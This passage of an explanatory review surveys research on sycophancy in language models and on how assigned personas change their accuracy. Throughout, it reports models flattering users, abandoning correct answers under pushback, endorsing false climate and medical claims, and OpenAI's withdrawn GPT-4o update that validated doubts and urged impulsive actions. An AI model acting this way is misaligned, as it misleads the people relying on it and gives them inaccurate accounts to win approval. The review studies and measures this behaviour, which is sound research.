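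Kim and colleagues conclude that models defend wrong answers more confidently. Another possible explanation is that many of the wrong first answers were "maybe", which the team noticed OpenAI's models tended to choose and keep. "Maybe" already allows for the user's doubts, so there is less reason to change it. Wrong answers would then last longer even if models had no general tendency to defend them. Separate results for "yes", "no" and "maybe" would settle this.

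### Climate facts under pressure

UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. One of the report's experiments challenged correct answers from 15 models. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News story, the researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and then presented fabricated evidence. Every model gave way at some point, and some endorsed the false claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

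The models answered about 90 per cent of neutral questions correctly. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, which would leave them right on somewhat more than half of the questions.

News outlets disagreed about what another of the report's figures, "eight in ten", measured. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* said that eight in ten models changed their responses. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* said that models abandoned correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. The New Indian Express' *AI models mislead on climate science, reveals UN study* said that models failed to answer accurately in eight out of ten cases. Global Issues and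 Das both said that eight in ten of the changes happened at the first sign of disagreement.

Only the version in Global Issues and Das fits the other numbers. If models had abandoned eight in ten of their right answers after one mild objection, accuracy would have fallen from 90 to about 18 per cent, a drop of 72 points instead of 31 to 35. If the figure is a share of the answers that changed, the first objection accounts for a drop of roughly 25 to 28 points. That is between a quarter and a third of the right answers, which is still a high rate when the user has only said that they disagree.

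The figure also means that claimed expertise and fabricated evidence, which came later, account for at most about two in ten of the changes. These tactics may be more effective than that suggests, because the least secure answers had already changed by then, and a user who began by claiming to be a climate scientist might have had more success. The coverage in Global Issues and Hindustan Times gives no separate figures for the two tactics, so it doesn't show whether a false claim's content matters more than the status of the person making it.

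Even the strongest models tested were right only 71 to 77 per cent of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. A model that often misjudges real evidence will probably struggle to recognise when invented evidence proves nothing, which suggests why invented evidence might change its answers.

### Authority compared with reasons

Pupils are useful for studying claims of authority because they can appeal to a teacher or a textbook without understanding the problem. *Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, tested eleven models in simulated conversations about school mathematics. After a model had given a right answer, appeals to authority were especially likely to make it switch to the pupil's wrong one. Objections that gave the pupil's reasoning did the least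 harm.

Encouragingly, this suggests that models can often spot a bad argument in mathematics. They can check a pupil's working, but not a claim that the teacher agrees with the pupil. The result may not extend to other subjects, since reasoned rebuttals often made models abandon right answers in Kim and Khashabi's tests.

The thesis also found that the models were more accurate when the pupil's first message suggested the right answer, and less accurate when it suggested a wrong one. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) had found the same with five older OpenAI models, whose accuracy rose or fell by up to 15 points depending on which answer the student mentioned. When the models in the thesis had to assess a pupil's reasoning instead, they did worst if the pupil expressed doubt about correct work, because they then reported misconceptions that weren't there, which could leave the pupil with a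 new mistake.

*Position: Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested tutoring conversations in six subjects. Models that resisted attempts to move the question into a different context could still give in when the pupil said "my notes say I'm right" or appealed to sympathy with "please don't tell me I'm wrong". A good tutor would respond kindly to the second plea but still correct the mistake.

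### Sympathy and agreement

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, argue that many tests of sycophancy mistake kindness for giving in to the user. In their example, a user believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A chatbot could say that the earth is round and also acknowledge how painful the experience was. Agreeing that the earth is flat would be sycophantic, but only lecturing the user about physics would ignore the humiliation. A test that penalizes any sign of sympathy would favor the lecture.

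The objection applies less to tests that measure only whether an answer changed. In the medical study, for instance, phrases such as "You raise a valid point" appeared in replies from both models that kept their answer and models that changed it. The difference seemed to lie in the rest of the reply. Gemini models tended to acknowledge the concern and then defend their answer, while Claude models tended to build on the concern and abandon their answer.

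FIGS scores sycophancy and sympathy separately. A language model plays the user for five messages and adapts them to the chatbot's replies. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 test sycophancy and 110 test whether the chatbot acknowledges what the user has shared, represents it accurately and respects their choices. In one of the paper's examples, a team leader suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The chatbot should keep saying that the intent is unproven if the user only insists on it, but change its view if the user produces a verified admission from the colleague.

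Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models released by September 2026 or earlier, first with an ordinary system prompt and then with one that told the model to put accuracy first. They tested four of the models with a third prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table gives failure rates for two models:

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sympathy | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: sympathy |
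|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it also made them colder, five of them significantly. A test of sycophancy alone would have missed this side effect. The third prompt avoided most of the coldness and still cut sycophancy by about half or more, but the researchers had tuned it against the same rules they used for scoring, so it may work less well elsewhere.

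These results seem more hopeful than the finding that steering and training can make models firmer but less open to correction. One of the FIGS rules checks whether a model changes its view when the user provides good evidence, and no model broke it under either of the first two prompts. This could mean telling models to prioritise accuracy leaves them open to evidence. But the rule may also be too easy to follow, and a verified confession is much clearer than most of the evidence users have.

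The failure rates don't represent ordinary conversations either. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that version. This makes the test harder in general and may make DeepSeek, one of the eight models tested, look worse than it is. A failure can also be minor, such as a single unjustified clause, and about two-thirds of the sycophancy failures under the ordinary prompt were minor.

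### Whether newer models hold firmer

In the medical study, newer models did not consistently hold their answers better than older ones. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on both kinds of question, but Gemini 3 Pro gave up more diagnoses than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept more of its one-word answers. We can't conclude much about newer models from the UNESCO experiment, because neither Global Issues nor Hindustan Times identifies the 15 models it used.

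Models have improved most clearly on problems they can work out for themselves. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, the newest OpenAI and Google models kept to correct solutions far more often than earlier ones. FIGS mostly covers situations that calculation can't settle, such as a dispute at work or in a family, and with the ordinary prompt even the newest models often gave way. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of sycophancy, at 26.2 per cent, but by far the highest rate of failures in sympathy. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September 2026, was the most sycophantic of the eight models.

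## Why models give way to users

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers reward it by accident. After training a model on example dialogues, a developer typically trains it further on judgments about which of several replies is better. If the people judging tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the model learns to agree.

### How training can reward agreement

The best-known version of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to score replies by predicting these choices. Finally, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If people reward agreement as well as accuracy, the reward model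 will too, and a wrong answer that agrees with the user can score higher than a right one that doesn't.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this effect in human preference data that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature influenced people's choices:

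P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ).

Here φᵢ is 1 if feature i favours reply A, −1 if it favours reply B and 0 if it favours neither. The weight αᵢ is the importance of that feature, and σ converts the total into a probability. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also counted in a reply's favour.

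The researchers also tested replies to 266 misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 rated a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic reply higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd-workers also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic replies probably fooled them rather than flattered them, because the misconceptions weren't their own and they couldn't look anything up.

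Reinforcement learning had a mixed effect on Claude 2's sycophancy. During this stage, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But it was already sycophantic when the stage began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributed too.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

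The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor safeguard because the new reward had encouraged the model to win users' approval.

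This is good evidence that user ratings can make a chatbot more sycophantic, but it doesn't isolate their effect. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company didn't report the obvious comparison with a version of the update that left out the ratings.

### Whether preferences are the main cause

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that most sycophancy appears before preference training. They tested three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. The table shows how often the models abandoned right answers after rebuttals and how often they echoed a user's opinions.

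| Test and model | Base model | After example dialogues | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttals, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttals, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
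| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The three base models gave way to rebuttals most often. Training on example dialogues made all three do so less often, but it also made them echo users' opinions more. In a third test, protecting the user's self-image when giving advice also increased most at this stage. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

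This weakens the claim that preferences are the main cause, but they could still be an indirect one. OpenAI says existing models write some of its example replies, and those models may have learned to agree from their own preference training. The study also doesn't test a reward based on live user ratings, like the one in the GPT-4o update. After preference training, OLMo 3's opinion score rose by nearly 12 points in a stage that rewards answers a computer can verify, and it isn't obvious why that would encourage agreement.

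*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), re-examined the preference data. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right.

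But when users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. The preference for agreement depends on who compares the replies and how the developer asks them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that rewarding justified agreement could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward, so even fairly sensible preferences could produce some sycophancy.

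Language models can also judge answers during training. In a further experiment, the Meta team trained a small Llama model using automated judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the experiment shows only that such instructions can increase it.

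### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

Researchers have looked inside language models to see how a user's opinion changes an answer. A model passes text through a series of layers, and at each layer every token has its own list of activations, which hold information about that token and its context. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the current one, giving some tokens more weight than others. The model predicts the next token from the activations at the last token, so information about the user's opinion has to get there to affect the answer.

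A technique called patching can show where in a model giving way to the user happens. Researchers run the model on two versions of a prompt, save some activations from the first run and insert them at the same place in the second. If the second run then produces the first run's answer, those activations helped determine it.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used patching on questions about science, medicine and engineering. They chose questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user said something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They then measured how much of the original preference each patch restored:

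recovery = (Δ patched − Δ opinion) / (Δ plain − Δ opinion).

Here Δ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the user's answer. Suppose Δ is 4 when the user gives no opinion and −2 when the user gives a wrong one. If a patch raises Δ from −2 to 1, recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 50 per cent.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, patching began to restore the right answer at around layer 12, though the model didn't start retrieving an answer until layer 17. The researchers confirmed where retrieval starts using a version that contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two options. Patching that version had almost no effect before layer 17. The opinion was therefore already in place when the model began retrieving its answer.

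A small set of early attention heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, carried most of this signal in Llama. Switching off a few of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions. In the Mistral and Gemma models they tested, the signal was spread over more heads.

Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as in the original test when the questions had no answer options, when the user suggested an answer after the model's first reply, and when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it. The heads therefore seem to carry the meaning of the user's opinion rather than its exact words.

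When the user only said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten heads were the same. Several of the heads that mattered only for this objection strongly encoded the model's original right answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. This would help explain Tran's finding that a supplied answer gives the model an alternative to switch to, while a bare objection mostly makes it abandon its own answer. But the evidence for suppression is less direct, because it comes from patching and probes rather than from switching these heads off.

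*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of an opinion make it persuasive. Seven small models adopted a user's wrong answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed that rate by at most 4.4 points for any given model, and the models' activations were very similar across levels of expertise. Opinions phrased as "I believe" were more persuasive than those phrased as "they believe". The models could reply with only a letter, so these results may not apply to longer conversations. In the Princeton thesis on school mathematics, appeals to a teacher or textbook were especially effective.

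### Flattery and two kinds of agreement

Praising a user and accepting their wrong sum are both sycophantic, but they may have different causes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. For example, a user might wrongly say that 18 − 12 is 5 and ask the model what it thinks. The researchers used only questions that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally.

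For each behaviour, they calculated a direction in the model's activations:

direction = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout.

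Steering the model along one of these directions changed the matching behaviour and left the other two nearly the same. Making a chatbot flatter people less may therefore do little to stop it from accepting their mistakes. The two agreement directions come from true and false claims about things the model knows, so they may partly reflect whether a claim is true rather than how much the model defers to the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how sycophancy relates to honesty.

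### Whether the right answer survives

When a sycophantic chatbot gives way to a user, the right answer is still in its weights. It is harder to tell whether the answer is also present in its activations at that moment, so it is unclear whether the chatbot is hiding the right answer to please the user, as people often imagine.

Wang and colleagues studied why models give way to users with the logit lens, which estimates the answer a model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B a plain question, its preference for the right answer grew in the later layers. When the prompt included a wrong opinion, the model never formed a strong preference for the right answer. This contradicts the idea that the model settles on the right answer and then discards it at the last moment.

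Chen and colleagues also found that when the user gave a wrong opinion, the attention heads that retrieve the answer strongly encoded the user's choice. But they note that the logit lens can miss information that isn't yet in a form the model can output, so it can't prove that the right answer is absent.

Other results suggest that models retain some knowledge of the truth. In the middle layers, the directions Vennemeyer and colleagues found separated agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones almost perfectly. In Tran's experiment, Qwen's P(True) score still distinguished right answers from wrong ones after a misleading objection. A model can therefore have enough information to recognise an error without having the right answer ready.

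The title of Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) makes a stronger claim. Pandey identified attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying, but Chen and colleagues argue that these heads probably track truthfulness, because Pandey found them by comparing right opinions with wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found that some heads encode the right answer after a bare objection, but this isn't decisive either, because those heads could be reading the model's first answer, which is still in the conversation.

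### Reducing sycophancy through training and steering

One way to reduce sycophancy in training is to improve the preference model that scores replies. Sharma and colleagues placed a user's request for truthful answers before each dialogue that the model scored. With this change, the model selected less sycophantic replies than the ordinary version did. When the ordinary version chose the best of 4,096 replies to the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of its choices were sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal model that always preferred the truth.

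Developers could also change the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of annotators and rebalancing the examples so that training doesn't reward agreement when the user needs correcting. Yang and colleagues propose starting earlier, with the pre-training text and the example dialogues. According to the survey *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to resist persuasion when their answers were right, which made them abandon fewer right answers. But Ma and colleagues found that training for firmness can also make a model less likely to accept good evidence.

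Steering has a similar problem. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether Llama 3 8B agreed with both sides of 25 topics. For example, one user said that cats are better than dogs, and another said the reverse. A model that agrees with both users is probably deferring to them, while a model that agrees with only one may have a stable preference. For factual topics, Buchan used pairs such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", where a good remedy should leave the model's agreement with the second statement unchanged.

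Buchan then steered the model along the difference between its average activations when it disagreed and when it agreed. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, its agreement fell from 93 to about 9 per cent. But it also became less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that vaccines don't cause autism. Buchan reports that agreement with true statements fell by 14 per cent in one comparison and 20 per cent in another. A test that used only false statements would not have shown this, because the model almost never agreed with them before steering.

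The model represented sycophantic and factual agreement differently, yet the steering direction affected both. Buchan calculated the direction from agreement in general, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues first separated true claims from false ones. This may explain why their steering was more selective, but their method requires examples with known answers. Buchan also tested only one small model. Similarly, when Lee steered models towards keeping their answers, they kept wrong answers too.

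Switching off opinion heads might also make the model ignore good corrections along with bad ones, if these heads carry opinions regardless of whether they are true. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy when the user gave a wrong opinion and when the user gave none, but neither measure shows whether the model would still accept a valid correction.

### What developers ask for and measure

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. The February 2025 version said that the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything and may politely push back when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests (OpenAI, 2025). The news site The Decoder quoted the document's aim of making the assistant "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The GPT-4o update came out about two months later, so the rule wasn't enough. OpenAI then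 promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a broader test of how well its models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). Reported compliance was 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The 596 prompts cover the whole document, so these totals don't measure how much sycophancy has fallen. The prompts also use simple, everyday situations rather than sustained pressure. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies and also scored highest, so the grading may have been biased towards its own replies.

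Anthropic measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, maintained its positions when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. In a passage Willison quoted in May 2026, the company reported sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

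These criteria describe what Anthropic wants Claude to do when users disagree. Like other tests of firmness, they don't show whether the positions Claude kept were sound, which is often hard to judge in conversations about relationships or faith.

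## How an assigned persona changes accuracy

In most tests, telling a chatbot to answer as an expert does little for its accuracy, and some other personas lower it. Assigning an expert role is still a popular way to try to get better answers, such as asking a model to play a mathematician so that it will do better mathematics. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a Reddit guide from June 2023 that told users to write "Act as a" followed by a role.

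### Ways of setting a persona

The simplest way to set a persona is a line in the prompt, such as "You are an expert in biology." A longer description can add the character's training, habits and way of speaking. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested expert roles using descriptions of three lengths.

Example dialogue can set a persona without describing it. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) gave models about a hundred lines of real conversation involving a child, never stated the child's age, and had the models continue as the child. Some products, including ChatGPT, also let users choose or customise a personality. Each menu option is probably a prewritten prompt, so experiments with prompts are the closest guide to its effects.

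All of these put the persona in the context. A developer can instead train the persona into the model's weights, so that it appears in every conversation. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) distinguishes this training from role-play, which gives the model an identity, such as a tutor or a historical figure. Persona training usually changes the model's manner but leaves it an AI assistant.

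### Expert roles and factual questions

The Wharton study *Playing Pretend* (December 2025) tested six models on hard multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Some prompts assigned an expert role that matched the question, and others assigned an expert in the wrong field or someone who knew very little, such as a toddler. A matching expert role made no significant difference to accuracy, except in Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. That exception could be a real feature of the model or chance. Experts in the wrong field made only marginal differences, while the low-knowledge roles generally lowered accuracy.

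Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks, with more than 21,000 questions in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. They measured the effect of a persona p as

advantage(p) = accuracy with p − accuracy with no persona.

An expert persona should never lower a chatbot's accuracy. Accuracy rose or did not change significantly on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best results came from Llama 3.1 70B when another model wrote a suitable expert persona for each question, such as an expert in ancient history. This raised accuracy on 37 per cent of tasks and lowered it on none. But when Gemma 2 27B played very narrow experts, accuracy fell on 22 per cent of tasks and rose on half as many.

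The researchers also gave the models details that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Victor" or "Your favorite color is green." These had a significant effect on accuracy in 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, usually lowering it, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Some of this effect comes from the scoring, which used the worst result from twelve names or six colours. The worst of twelve results will often fall below the baseline by chance. A separate analysis that didn't select the worst cases still found that names and colours lowered accuracy on average.

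Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details helped only the largest ones, which had at least 70 billion parameters. The extra instructions tended to make the smaller models perform worse.

### Better refusals and worse recall

Hu and colleagues found clearer evidence that personas reduce accuracy. In their main comparison, a model answered 71.6 per cent of MMLU questions correctly with no persona, 68.0 per cent with a very short expert persona and 66.3 per cent with a long one. They argue that a persona strengthens behaviour learned in post-training, such as tone and refusals, but interferes with recalling facts learned in pre-training.

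One of their examples asks for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Only a pair of ones totals less than 3, so the answer is 35/36. Mistral 7B answered correctly with no persona, but with the persona of a mathematics expert, it claimed that nine outcomes total less than 3.

The team also tested a "safety monitor" persona, which raised the share of attacks refused on one benchmark, JailbreakBench, from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. These tests measured only refusals of harmful requests, so they don't show whether the persona also made the model refuse harmless ones.

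The results for five models, without a persona and then with an expert matched to the type of question, were:

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Open-ended replies (score out of 10) | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3% → 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5% → 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9% → 62.0% |
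| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% → 50.5% | 6.51 → 6.73 | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% → 34.4% | 6.78 → 6.73 | 0.0% → 0.0% |

MMLU accuracy fell in every model, and refusals rose in all three models that already refused some requests. The evidence that expert personas improve writing is weaker. Hu and colleagues say these personas consistently help with tone and format, but Mistral's scores fell in all eight categories of open-ended question, including writing and role-play. Many of the other changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In Qwen, for instance, the coding expert persona lowered the coding score by 0.65 points, but the lower score had a margin of error of one point.

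The team built a system called PRISM to keep the benefits of personas without the harm. The model writes questions for each expert persona, answers them with and without the persona, and compares the two answers twice, with their order swapped. If the answer given with the persona wins both times, it becomes training material for an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights. A gate then turns the adapter on or off for each new question.

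In Qwen, the gate used the adapter for about 6 per cent of MMLU questions and about three-quarters of the safety tests. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7 per cent, and refusals rose to 63.7 per cent, an increase about half as large as the expert prompt produced. In Llama, PRISM kept MMLU accuracy at its original level but didn't increase refusals. The gate therefore preserves factual recall mainly by not using the adapter.

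### Whether "no benefit" and "harm" conflict

The findings that personas don't improve accuracy and that they reduce it are partly compatible, since a small loss can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The studies also tested different models. Hu and colleagues tested only small ones and found that models trained more heavily to follow system prompts lost more accuracy.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested two of the same models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and rarely found significant harm, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. Differences in the personas, questions or scoring must account for the rest.

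With an expert persona, Llama's accuracy on the social science questions in MMLU fell from 77.3 per cent to 21.8 per cent. Even a model that guessed every answer would score about 25 per cent, because each question has four options. Llama's lower score suggests that it often stopped giving an answer the test could count, perhaps because it began to explain or to speak in character. Personas picked without regard to the subject lowered Llama's overall score almost as much, so the expertise itself was probably not the cause.

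The subject of the question doesn't neatly explain the difference between the two findings either. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert personas helped or made no difference in history, but hurt or made no difference in physics and engineering. On Hu and colleagues' open-ended questions, the pattern was closer to the reverse, as scores rose in science and fell in the humanities. But another language model scored those replies for overall quality, so a better-organised reply could earn a higher score without containing more correct facts.

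An expert role therefore does little to help a chatbot answer factual questions, and it may make a small model less accurate. It makes more sense to use a role to set the style of a reply, although those results also vary between models.

### Wrong answers that suit the role

A chatbot sometimes has to give a wrong answer to play a persona accurately. Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children between one and six years old in 1,296 simulated conversations with a parent. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks the child where Maxi will look. The correct answer is the cupboard, because Maxi didn't see his mother move the chocolate, but real three-year-olds often get this wrong.

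Older simulated children did better and spoke in longer, more complex sentences. GPT-4 matched the development of real children more closely than GPT-3.5 did. It was sometimes too accurate for the child's age, particularly when it had only the sample conversation to go by. A test of accuracy alone would have counted those replies as successes, even though they made the role-play worse.

*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) gives an example of a weak performance that is useful: a simulated pupil who makes mistakes so that real pupils can learn by explaining them. Hu and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that models fail at such roles. Getting a few well-studied childhood tasks wrong may be easier for a model than making a struggling pupil's mistakes throughout a mathematics problem.

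To measure whether models play a role faithfully, Luz de Araujo and colleagues put personas in the order one would expect, such as by education, and compared this with the order of their scores. They used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of personas:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs.

Suppose the college-graduate persona outscores the primary-school persona, as expected, but the postgraduate persona scores between them. Two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. If all three pairs were in the expected order, τ would be 1.

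In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with the persona's education level on 51 to 88 per cent of tasks. The smaller Llama and Gemma models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no clear relationship. On average, each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 3.5 points across the six levels tested.

An assigned persona can mislead someone who chose it for its style. A parent might ask a chatbot to explain vaccines as a seven-year-old would, hoping for simple words, and get a seven-year-old's mistakes too. The reply may not show whether an error is part of the role or the model's own. Asking for an explanation that a seven-year-old could understand doesn't ask the model to imitate a child's knowledge. The mistakes are misleading however much the role changes what the model internally represents as true.

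### Whether persona effects carry over

Someone who finds a persona that works will probably reuse it with a newer model or slightly different wording. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier measurements of a persona's effects still apply after such changes. They studied 57 attributes, such as age, gender and tolerance for risk, in seven pairs of small open models, each made up of a base model and a later version with more training. The two-option questions covered opinions, decisions and social judgements, so the results concern how a persona affects the model's choices rather than its factual accuracy.

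Their measure starts with the log odds of choosing option A over option B,

z = log P(A) − log P(B),

and defines a persona effect as the change in z when one attribute changes and everything else stays the same. If a cautious persona chooses the safe option 73 per cent of the time, z is about 1. If a bold persona chooses it half the time, z is 0, so the effect of caution is 1. The researchers then fitted a multiplier, or gain, that describes how such an effect grows or shrinks between two versions of a model.

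The first stage of OLMo-3's training strengthened persona effects for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Fitting a separate multiplier to each combination predicted answers to new questions slightly better than using one shared multiplier. The typical error in log odds fell from 1.054 to 1.010.

These patterns didn't transfer well. Zhou and colleagues applied one model pair's multipliers to another in 42 combinations. In 40 of them, the rescaled multipliers predicted worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new model. A more flexible way of transferring them avoided significant losses but brought no significant benefit. When the prompt was reworded, measuring the effects again gave better predictions than reusing the old measurements in all six pairs tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt often did little harm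 to the predictions.

Traits also had less influence when the persona was more detailed. In base models, a trait inside a full character profile kept only 2 to 10 per cent of the effect it had on its own. A strong response to a persona isn't necessarily a realistic one. When the researchers compared the models' answers for four kinds of social group with real US survey answers, the models got the direction of the difference right 57 to 70 per cent of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95 per cent of the time.

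Accuracy may be more stable than opinion, because the right answer is the same for every persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found fairly consistent effects across models, especially within one family. But the large difference between two studies of Llama-3.1-8B suggests that accuracy results also depend heavily on the set-up, so results from one expert prompt are a weak guide to results from another prompt or model.

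### Models trained to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues studied a friendly manner, which is much more common in chatbots than a childish one. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. The trained models showed more empathy, used more informal language and offered more reassurance.

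They also made more mistakes. On plain questions, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The study's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average for plain questions was 7.43 points. That is still a large increase for models whose original error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent.

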